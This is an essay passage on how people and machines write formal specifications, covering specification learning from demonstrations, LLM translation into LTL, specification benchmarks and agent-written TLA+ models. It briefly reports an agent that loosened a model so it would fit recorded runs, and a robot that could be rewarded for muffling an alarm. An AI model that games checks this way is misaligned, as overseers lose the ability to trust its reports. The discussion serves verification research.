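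A difference between formulas doesn't show which one is right. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) reports the same limitation for FRET, a tool used in the study to formalise requirements for a robot that helps people dress. Formalising them exposed unstated assumptions about timing, but the tool could not determine the correct time limits.

When independently written versions disagree, people should investigate the disagreement rather than accept the majority's answer. Bishop compares experiments in which researchers ran several programs against each other to find faults. In one, they examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed, and found 31 of 33 faults. In two others, they counted a fault as found only if a majority of the programs was right, and found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The experiments also used different programs, so the procedure may explain only part of the gap.

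The experiment with the 31 faults reused programs from an earlier project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection system. When the researchers first compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults were in only one program, and two were in two. Separate teams can therefore expose gaps in the text they share, because they fill the gaps differently. But comparison could not have revealed a fault that all three teams shared, and the later experiment found a common fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. Bishop warns that relying too much on such methods may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

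### Authors who work together

Keeping authors apart can limit communication that helps prevent errors. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against mistaken requirements. A specification project could keep its authors apart but let them all question the site manager, though they may all miss anything the manager forgets to mention.

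The alternative is to have people write one text together. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, students working alone got 5.6 percent of spreadsheet cells wrong, pairs 3.8 percent and groups of four 1.9 percent. These figures are very close to what we would expect if each additional person caught 30 percent of the remaining mistakes, which is also a typical detection rate for a single code reviewer. The additional members therefore seem to have worked like reviewers.

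In one experiment, 79 percent of spreadsheets made by people working alone contained a mistake, compared with 78 percent for pairs and 64 percent for groups of four. In a later study, groups of three got 1.0 percent of cells wrong, compared with 4.6 percent for individuals, and only 27 percent of the groups' spreadsheets contained a mistake. Both experiments were small, with 11 groups of four in the first and 15 groups of three in the second.

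Nobody seems to have compared four people writing a specification as a group with four people writing separately. Working together should resolve misunderstandings sooner, but a confident member who misreads "until" may persuade the others, leaving no disagreement for software to find. An organisation could get some of the benefits of both by having people write separately, then meet to discuss the traces on which their formulas differ.

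### Machines as separate authors

Separate human authors are expensive, but language models can write many versions of a formula cheaply. This helps catch errors only if different models make different mistakes.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI agents, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those did not fail on any of a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

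The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Some Gemini programs failed because the specification defined an angle ambiguously, although Knight and Leveson had thought it had no such flaw. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

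Models share wrong answers on general questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 13 percent. On another set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to find by comparing the models' answers.

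If the errors in *N* answers have an average correlation of ρ, the answers are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating unknown quantities, so 30 of their answers were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from a single model were typically worth about 1.1, so asking the same model repeatedly added almost nothing. *Hidden Clones* (2026) similarly estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three independent voters.

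Even these figures can be too optimistic about the hardest items. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest then available, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model based on the correlation between pairs predicted 2.1 percent. Chen proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail together, so an organisation that measured only those correlations could underestimate how many mistakes all its machine authors share.

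*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) again illustrates why it is more useful to treat disagreement among models as a warning than to settle it by majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. If the models were writing formulas for the loading bay, the site manager could often identify the right one by looking at the traces on which their versions differ.

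## Whether the specification can be learned from demonstrations

A site manager who can't read linear temporal logic (LTL) can still watch a recording of a robot and tell whether it did anything wrong. Some researchers conclude that people should show machines what they want and let software infer the specification, so that nobody has to translate a written rule.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) points out that an apprentice can tell whether somebody has done a task correctly long before being able to do it well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and colleagues, 2016) starts from people's tendency to misstate their objectives, and proposes giving a machine no fixed purpose but designing it so that it is guaranteed to work out the right one over time. Sanjit Seshia's group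 at Berkeley also uses demonstrations, but it infers logical formulas, which engineers can verify a system against. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues including Russell and Seshia, suggests that a learning process could supply a distribution of safety specifications.

### Formulas from labelled traces

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, ask people only to sort traces into good and bad. Their software looks for an LTL formula that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one. It checks one-part formulas first, then two-part formulas, and so on, so the first match it finds is one of the shortest possible.

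Neider and Gavran tested software that learns formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) from example traces. They used 192 sets of ten-step traces, which they generated from common LTL patterns. The software often ran out of time on sets with more than about 2,000 steps in total. A faster version finds formulas for a few traces at a time and combines them in a decision tree. It solved all 192 sets in an average of 21 seconds, and its formulas were 1.41 times as long on average.

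The software looks for short formulas because one that lists every difference between the good and bad traces always fits them but doesn't help classify the next trace. Still, the shortest formula may not be the one people want. Suppose the site manager labels two recordings. In the good one, the alarm sounds at step 3 and the robot waits outside until clearance at step 9. In the bad one, the robot enters at step 4 and clearance comes at step 6. The formula ¬bay U clear separates them with four parts, while (c) has seven. But the shorter formula doesn't mention the alarm, so even when no alarm had sounded, it would keep the robot out until somebody gave a clearance that nobody had a reason to give. A recording of an ordinary delivery, labelled good, would rule it out. Several equally short formulas can also fit the same traces, and length alone doesn't determine which one to choose.

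### Formulas from good examples alone

Companies are more likely to have recordings of good behaviour than of bad. A formula that accepts everything fits good examples perfectly, so the software needs a reason to prefer stricter ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, provide one by comparing the demonstrator with a robot that acts at random. Let *p* be the share of *N* demonstrations that satisfy a formula and *r* the chance that a random robot satisfies it. If *p* is at least *r*, the formula's probability is roughly proportional to

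exp(*N* × [*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))]).

If every demonstration satisfies the formula, its score is (1/*r*)ᴺ, where *r* is the probability that a random robot would satisfy it and N is the number of demonstrations. With five demonstrations, a formula that a random robot would satisfy 10 percent of the time scores 5⁵, or 3,125, times as high as one that it would satisfy 50 percent of the time.

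In a small grid-world experiment, a robot already had the rule that it must reach a charging tile without touching lava. The software had to learn a second rule from five demonstrations, that a robot that has stepped in water must dry off before charging. It searched 930 candidate formulas in about 95 seconds and returned exactly that rule. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method that identifies a task from only one or two expert demonstrations.

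Shah and colleagues use Bayesian inference, which scores each formula by multiplying its prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations if the formula is right. Their formulas are lists of conditions, and each extra condition doubles the likelihood of any demonstration that satisfies the whole list. A strict formula with a low prior probability can therefore outscore a simpler one if enough demonstrations satisfy it. When the likelihood ignored the number of conditions, the method favoured simple formulas that ruled out little. Because demonstrators can make mistakes, Shah and colleagues set the penalty for violations so that one demonstration that violates a formula cancels out four that satisfy it.

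In the main physical test, six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times. The intended rules were to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, put out whatever the meal required, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With one prior, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With another, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations included an extra rule that the fork must go down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke that rule, and they offset the evidence from 16 of the 67 that happened to follow it.

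This software added an extra rule because it could not tell a habit from a requirement, whereas the people who wrote LTL for Greenman and colleagues most often left something out. Shah and colleagues consider such a rule harmless for a robot that sets the table, since the result is still correct. It would matter more if the formula were used to judge other people's work or block a robot's actions.

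### Constraints from what people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer prohibitions from demonstrations. Their method starts with a known reward, such as a preference for short routes, and predicts how people would behave if nothing were forbidden. If many of the predicted routes cross a grid square that no demonstrator enters, that square is probably forbidden.

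Without a limit, the constraints that best explain the demonstrations would forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, choosing whichever rules out the most predicted behaviour, and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same compromise as a penalty on the size of the constraint set, with a weight that somebody has to choose.

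In one experiment, researchers learned the reward from people walking through an empty space, then had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The software found part of the obstacle but also marked three squares that were not part of it. A looser stopping rule would have found more of the obstacle but could have marked more squares incorrectly.

In a simulated example with 100 demonstrations, the software failed to learn that moving diagonally up and to the left was prohibited. The goal was to the right, so nobody would have moved that way even if it had been allowed. People can therefore teach a prohibition by example only if they would otherwise have some reason to break it. All the demonstrations must also obey it, because a single violation makes the software discard the correct constraint.

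### A written reward as evidence

People can also write a specification and have the robot treat it as evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The robot uses this assumption to infer from the written reward which rewards the designer might have wanted.

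In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer expects only dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward for reaching the target while staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava. The designer's map had no lava, so any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the written reward is no evidence that lava is harmless. The robot therefore plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava. The same caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so they suggest that it should ask the designer.

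Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. People wrote a separate reward for each environment, and software inferred a common reward that would explain them all. Compared with writing one reward for all the environments at once, this took 51.4 percent less time on average and reduced the shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments by 69.8 percent. In the grid-world study, which had 30 participants and five maps, the researchers showed people the correct route and asked for a reward that would produce it. The participants therefore didn't have to work out what they wanted, which is often the harder part.

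Inverse reward design also depends on the written reward working in the environment its author had in mind. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that failed even there. A robot given the reward that kept an agent at the water forever would conclude that the designer probably wanted similar behavior.

### Demonstrations at the loading bay

Suppose a worker drives the warehouse robot by remote control while software records the steps and chooses among the three formulas.

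| What the recordings contain | Formulas that still fit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deliveries with no alarm | (a), (b) and (c) |
| Also an alarm while the robot is outside, which waits for clearance | (b) and (c), with (a) much less likely |
| Also an alarm after which clearance never comes, and the robot stays out | (c), with (a) much less likely |
| Also an alarm while the robot is in the bay, which leaves at the next step | Only (a) accepts every recording |

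When no alarm sounds, the "if" part of each formula is false, so all three accept any behavior. A method that prefers the strictest formula might choose "the alarm never sounds", if that is among its candidates. Training a robot on that rule would reward it for muffling the alarm.

One alarm with the robot outside doesn't show which formula is correct either. All three formulas accept a robot that waits, but (a) also allows it to drive in. If the worker had a delivery to make and would have driven in nine times out of ten when allowed to, waiting is ten times as likely under (b) or (c) as under (a).

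Distinguishing (b) from (c) requires a demonstration in which clearance never comes. But every recording ends, and clearance might have come a minute later, so somebody has to decide that the recording represents an endless wait.

The last recording contains the case that the writer of (c) forgot, but it makes the software's answer worse. If the list contains only these three formulas and the software requires every demonstration to satisfy the result, it will return (a), which lets the robot ignore every later alarm. Shah and colleagues' penalty would allow the software to keep (c) if there were enough other recordings, but only by treating the most informative recording as a mistake. The software can learn the right rule only if somebody has included a formula in the list that gives the robot time to leave.

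Such recordings are also rare. Suppose the alarm sounds once in 10,000 steps, each recording lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot spends a tenth of its time in the bay. The alarm will sound while the robot is there in about one recording in 100, so the company would need about 300 recordings for a 95 percent chance of capturing it at least once. The site manager could get the data sooner by staging alarms, but this would leave out the cases nobody thought of, which enough recordings of real work will include.

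### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, infers a reward from behaviour. More demonstrations don't always help identify the intended reward, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, under which any behaviour is optimal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of several kinds. The ambiguity is often harmless if the robot will work in the same environment, because the remaining rewards lead to the same best behaviour there. If the environment changes, they can lead to different behaviour.

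Suppose a robot that takes a shortcut through a warehouse gets through cleanly half the time and knocks over a box the other half. One possible reward is 4 for a clean run and −2 for a knocked-over box, and another is the reverse. Both average 1, so they favor the shortcut equally, and no number of demonstrations in that warehouse can distinguish them. In a more crowded warehouse, where the robot hits a box nine times out of ten, the first reward averages −1.4 and the second 3.4, so a robot that had learned the second would take the shortcut and hit the boxes.

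Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, as here, the data may leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the original one. Other assumptions can narrow the range of possible rewards, but people have to supply them.

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that demonstrators act optimally or make mistakes in a simple random pattern. Skalse and colleagues note that real people rarely fit either description. Inverse reward design assumes that designers' errors are independent, but an author who misreads "until" will misread it every time.

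Even a perfectly rational person may not behave as the software expects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In their example, the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. The human's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02, but a robot that assumes the human is maximising immediate reward would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that recognises this as teaching will make 50 of each, worth 50.

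The human gives up 0.02 in reward by teaching and gains 4.1. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to teach also gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than expert demonstrations did. The robot did best when it expected the human to be somewhat imperfect, and worse when it expected either perfect or random behaviour. The off-switch game, a later model of whether a robot would let people turn it off, also centres on uncertainty about the human's reward.

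### What people still write, and what they can read

When software learns a specification from demonstrations, people no longer write the formula, but they still define the candidates it is chosen from. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues supplied four colours and a small grammar, which together produced the 930 candidates. Shah and colleagues defined when each piece of tableware counted as in place and how close a wrist could come to the centrepiece.

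They also chose the forms a rule could take. Their form for "do this before that", with alarm, clear and bay filled in, is alarm → (¬bay U clear), which is version (a) of the loading-bay rule. It made sense for setting a table because the meal was fixed before anyone started, so the condition had to hold only at step 0. For a warehouse, it would leave out the "always" and require that clearance eventually come, and no demonstration could correct either flaw.

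Neider and Gavran's software doesn't need formula templates, but people still choose the propositions it uses. If *clear* is true whenever a signal arrives, whoever sends it, then a recording in which a supervisor gives permission is identical to one in which the robot clears itself. The site manager would want to label the first good and the second bad, but no formula over those propositions could separate them.

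A learned formula still has an important advantage over a learned reward because people can read it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reward learned from demonstrations of reaching a charger without touching lava. It worked on the original map, but after they removed one charging tile, the route with the highest reward went through lava. This was not obvious from the reward's numbers. The formula for the same task includes the rule that the robot must never touch lava, and an engineer can add another rule with "and".

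Readers can also find mistakes in a learned formula. Shah and colleagues could see the rule about the fork and spoon, then go back to the recordings and count how many broke it. In a learned reward, the same habit might have appeared only as a slightly larger number. Readers still need to understand the logic, though, and will find an unwanted rule more easily than a missing one.

A learned formula may therefore be most useful alongside a written one. An author who writes from memory tends to leave things out, while software that learns from recordings tends to add people's habits, so the two should share fewer mistakes than two authors who work the same way. Software could compare the formulas and show the site manager a trace on which they differ, such as one where a robot leaves the bay just after the alarm. The comparison would still miss forged clearances, because the workers who make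 the recordings don't forge them and the author's vocabulary has no word for who sent the signal.

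## Whether machines can write the specification

Software that learns from demonstrations still needs people to supply its vocabulary and candidate formulas. A large language model can propose both. Given the site manager's sentence about the alarm, it will choose the propositions, write an LTL formula and explain the formula in English.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will make formal verification a normal part of software engineering. For most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. Language models make proofs cheaper, and their mistakes do little harm because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. Like Ammann, Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, but considers writing one "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. Kleppmann also expects AI agents to help by translating between English and the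 formal language. Some subtleties may get lost in translation, but Kleppmann thinks this "seems like a manageable risk".

The risk of a bad translation is harder to manage than the risk of a bad proof, because nothing automatically rejects a bad translation. A model that writes an invalid proof gets an error message and tries again, but it gets no message if it mistranslates the loading-bay rule as version (a), which applies only at step 0.

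### From a sentence to an accepted formula

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses that name for the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. These can be as modest as a few test cases or as demanding as a contract that a verifier proves for every input. A pipeline for temporal rules might work like this:

1. A person states the requirement in ordinary language.
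2. A language model writes several candidate formulas.
3. Software discards candidates that break the rules of the language or conflict with the rest of the specification.
4. Software looks for situations that the remaining candidates treat differently, and asks the person what should happen in each.
5. The person accepts a formula that agrees with all the answers.

How much step 3 achieves depends on the check. Suppose another clause requires the warehouse robot to keep returning to the bay to unload. Some traces satisfy both that clause and version (c), such as one in which the alarm never sounds, so a simple consistency check finds no conflict. A stricter check tests whether the robot can satisfy both clauses whatever the alarm and the clearance signal do. It can't, because clearance may never come.

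Lahiri illustrates step 4 with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed entirely. A language model typically picks the more likely reading and doesn't mention the other. But if it writes several candidates, software can run them all on that list and, if the results differ, ask which one the user wants, so the user never has to read a formula.

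TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, has users judge examples of what the code should do. When a user requests code that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder prompts them to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people judge examples much more easily than code.

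Lahiri warns that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Tests, consistency checks and second opinions from other models are only substitutes for the user's judgement, and users can judge only the cases that somebody puts to them. Comparing (b) with (c), for instance, would still not lead the software to ask who sends the clearance signal.

A language model could still generate that question because its training text covers warehouses as well as logic, which is its main advantage over software that only compares formulas. It might also generate a question about what happens if the robot is already inside. But the developers have to prompt the model for questions, because a model prompted for a formula will usually just write one.

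### How often the drafts are right

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* measured how accurately language models translate temporal rules into formulas. Six models released during 2025 each tried five times to translate each of 15 sentences from real requirements documents, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The success rate on a single attempt ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, the models got at least one formula right for 87 to 93 percent of the sentences.

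Models got 17 to 37 percent of formulas wrong, while the experienced researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study got 28 percent wrong. The comparison is rough because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that people had gotten wrong before, but their sentences were shorter and cleaner than those in requirements documents. Still, the models seem to have done about as well as people who know the logic, and newer models probably do better.

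About a quarter of the 450 formulas were wrong, some for several reasons. The table lists the main kinds of fault, with a hypothetical example of each at the loading bay.

| Fault | Formulas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omits part of the requirement | 32 | The formula never mentions clearance, so the robot can never go back in |
| Badly formed proposition | 29 | A single proposition means "the robot stays out until cleared" |
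| Can accept behaviour that the requirement forbids | 23 | The duty applies only to a robot that was outside when the alarm sounded |
| Lacks a temporal operator | 18 | Version (a), without "always" |
| Implies something that the requirement doesn't | 7 | Version (b), which requires clearance to come |
| Wrong syntax | 2 | The formula uses a symbol that the software can't read |

A syntax check is the easiest part of the pipeline to automate, but it would have caught almost none of these faults.

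The models had most trouble with a rule that allows manual override of a control system except under two conditions. They got it right in only 17 percent of attempts. A typical formula required override to be available whenever neither condition held. It didn't forbid override when one of the conditions did hold, because the "if" part was then false and the formula was satisfied whether or not override was available. Many safety rules, like this one, consist of a permission and an exception.

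The next worst result, 27 percent, was for a rule that only the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Models often translated one half of the rule and dropped the other. But all 30 attempts succeeded on a rule about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, which the researchers had rated hard. Its wording closely follows the structure of LTL.

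More attempts help only if someone can tell which formula is right, and the study notes that this person would probably need some knowledge of temporal logic. It suggests that people without that knowledge could read the model's explanation of its formula or look at a timeline drawn from the formula. The timeline is probably the better safeguard, because software draws it from the formula, whereas a model that has misread the sentence may well repeat the misreading in its explanation.

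### Scores on small programs

Researchers have tested models more thoroughly on specifications for short programs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks, each with a specification that people checked. One task is to delete the item at position *k* from an array, where positions start at 0. The specification requires *k* to be less than the array's length. A draft that requires *k* to be less than the length minus one is too strict, because it excludes the last item. A draft that allows *k* to equal the length is too loose, because there is no item at that position.

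Software scores a draft by trying to prove that the draft agrees with the checked specification. If it can't, it compares the two on test cases. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, got 52.3 percent of specifications right on its first attempt.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, report much higher scores. They also trained a model for the task, AuXSpec-27B, rewarding it when its specifications agreed with test cases. The table gives first-attempt scores on the *VERINA* tasks.

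| Model | From the description alone | With example test cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| AuXSpec-27B | 84.5% | 91.9% |

Adding test cases to the prompt doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, even though the scoring used different cases. Examples may convey things that a description leaves out, as they did for TiCoder's users. But some of the low scores may come from faulty measurement. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks in four configurations, and 357 of the 469 failures they recorded involved errors in the testing software.

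Other scores are too high because the tests are too easy. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expanded the *VERINA* test suites more than 83-fold, partly by searching for wrong outputs that a flawed specification would accept. GPT-5.5's score fell from 68.8 to 44.4 percent. Claude Opus 5's score would fall from 77.8 to about 50 percent if it shrank in the same proportion, though a stronger model may lose less.

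In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications in Rocq for 164 short problems, then had models prove that each specification accepted the correct outputs. The best model's specifications passed for only 28 percent of the problems. But at most 30 percent of specifications written by experts passed the proofs for correct outputs. The proofs were the obstacle, so the 28 percent is a poor measure of how well the model writes specifications.

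Converting these results to errors per line allows a rough comparison with human error rates. The median *VERINA* specification is four lines long. If errors were independent, a model that gets 84.5 percent of specifications of that length right would get about 4 percent of lines wrong, and one that gets 91.9 percent right would get about 2 percent wrong. Both rates are within Panko's range of 2 to 5 percent for careful people. GPT-5.5's score on the harder tests would mean getting about 18 percent of lines wrong. Machines draft far faster than people, but there is little evidence yet that they could write a long specification without mistakes.

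### Drafts that pass the checks and are still wrong

Anyone planning to rely on such a pipeline most needs to know what share of the specifications that pass its automatic checks are wrong. Wang and colleagues provide a figure for a collection they built with language models. Each specification states what counts as a correct output twice, once in a general logical form and once in a form that a computer can run on test cases. They accepted only specifications that passed both the tests and a review by other models. One of the researchers then reviewed 300 problems by hand and found errors in 21, or 7 percent. In nine of the 21, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that the versions agreed could not have exposed it.

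The researchers also reviewed 100 specifications that their trained models had written and the checks had accepted. Ten were wrong, all in the part that defines which inputs are valid. Nair and colleagues show why this part needs a separate check. They wrote a specification that separated every right output from every wrong one in the tests, but its condition on inputs excluded all the inputs it was supposed to cover, so any program would satisfy it.

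Tolmach and Klaus describe a mathematical version of the same mistake. A researcher asked a model to formalise a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote a theorem in which *x* had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true, and the false statement can be proved.

People make such mistakes too. Nair and colleagues examined one benchmark's specification for the area of a triangle. It has a misplaced condition, so it constrains the result only if the base is 0, and it would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's draft for the same task correctly required an area of 3. Software that scores drafts by their agreement with the benchmark would have marked this draft down.

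### What "verified" can mean

When a model writes both the program and the specification, a verifier's approval may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's pipeline, in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, and the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 samples. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted samples had a postcondition (a statement about the program's output) that referred to a separately stated specification. Another 94.7 percent had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program finishes, but not whether it returns the right answer.

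The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty, because an author can write a meaningful condition directly into the program. The prompt they reproduced didn't ask for postconditions, and its example had none, so the model followed the example. Most of the code was also right, with 92.6 percent of samples passing the basic tests. But the 99.1 percent is not the share of programs proved correct.

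Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline is stricter. One agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and software rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11 percent) and 229 of 1,545 (15 percent) still failed hidden tests. They don't attribute all of these failures to the specifications, since the tests or the translation from Dafny to Rust could also be at fault.

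In the second set, 1,316 samples were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41 percent) also passed a check of the specification itself, which included running its postcondition against wrong outputs. So even when the program was right and the proof valid, the specification often did not fully define what the program had to do.

### Specifications drawn from existing code

Many systems have code but no written requirements, and an AI model can read the code instead. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that runs many processes at once. Its agents read the code, documentation, bug reports and revision history. They then write a model of the system in TLA+, the language Amazon's engineers use, and a list of invariants, which are properties that must always hold. *Specula* also records real runs and checks that the TLA+ model allows them. A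 model checker then searches for ways to break an invariant, and the agents try to reproduce each violation in the real code.

*Specula* found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The team has reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68 of those so far. One, present since 2021, could freeze a widely used parallel-computing library. The team used to spend months writing similar specifications by hand, while *Specula* took 1.4 to 9.9 hours per system. The agents found 49 of the bugs just by reading the code and writing the model. Engineers also find errors by writing formal specifications, so machines seem to share this benefit.

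Comparing the specification with recorded runs of the system matters because a language model may otherwise describe a different system. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, it produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The task was part of a benchmark in which the strongest models scored close to 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on matching the code.

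Agents can also cheat on the comparison, since the easiest way to make a model fit a recorded run is to loosen the model. In one case, an agent let a server overwrite part of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then fitted the recorded runs, but it also allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the system had already guaranteed to keep. *Specula* caught this because the loosened model broke an invariant taken from the protocol. Invariants are needed because recorded runs expose a model that is too strict, not one that is too loose.

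This protection depends on the invariants being right, and agents write those too. The usual rule for such databases is that an entry counts as committed only when most servers have saved it to disk. *Specula* found that MongoDB can be set to count an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster but less safe. The revision history showed that this was deliberate, so *Specula* replaced the rule with a weaker one that MongoDB follows.

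That was probably correct, but the same procedure could turn a mistake into a rule. Cheng and colleagues require agents to cite evidence for each invariant, such as a comment or a change to the code. But a programmer who misunderstands a requirement also leaves comments and changes that support the misunderstanding. *Specula* can find places where the code departs from its protocol or contradicts itself, but it is much less likely to find a fault repeated consistently in the code, its tests and its documentation. Wang and colleagues likewise note that methods for writing specifications from existing programs assume the code is correct.

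Suppose the warehouse's current software treats any message on the network as clearance. An agent reading that software would define *clear* the same way. The recorded runs would fit this definition because a supervisor sent the message in every one. But the resulting specification would let a new robot clear itself by sending a message, and the agent could cite a line of the existing code to justify the definition.

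An AI system that learned its behaviour in training provides even less evidence of what people intended, because it has no comments or revision history to explain why it acts as it does. An agent writing the specification could work only from records of the system's behaviour, which would not show whether people wanted that behaviour.

Giving models correct code doesn't necessarily help them write specifications either. When Ye and colleagues added a correct program to the description, the models did about as well as with the description alone, or slightly worse.

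### Choosing examples or checking a long text

Kleppmann's prediction is most convincing if people only have to answer questions about examples. The site manager would read short stories about the robot and say which ones are acceptable, without ever seeing a formula.

People can also answer the software's questions wrongly. Suppose a specification has 100 clauses and the software needs three answers to settle each. If people get 2 percent of the 300 answers wrong, they make six mistakes, compared with two if they had written the clauses themselves with the same error rate. If judging an example is as reliable as typing, for which Panko gives an error rate of 0.2 to 0.5 percent, they would make about one. The real number is probably between one and six, and people might notice some wrong answers when a later answer contradicts them. Even with examples to help them, the developers using TiCoder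 misjudged 16 percent of the code they saw.

If a machine writes the specification, people have to check a long text they did not write. Cheng and colleagues think human review of machine-written specifications is expensive and unreliable. In an example from Lahiri, expert reviewers rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. An empty result always satisfies these requirements, a flaw that the experts missed and automated tests revealed.

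If 7 percent of specifications that pass the automatic checks are wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' review, a system with 100 such specifications would have about seven wrong ones. A reviewer who normally finds 60 percent of errors would miss about three of them, and probably more, because the checks would already have caught the easy errors.

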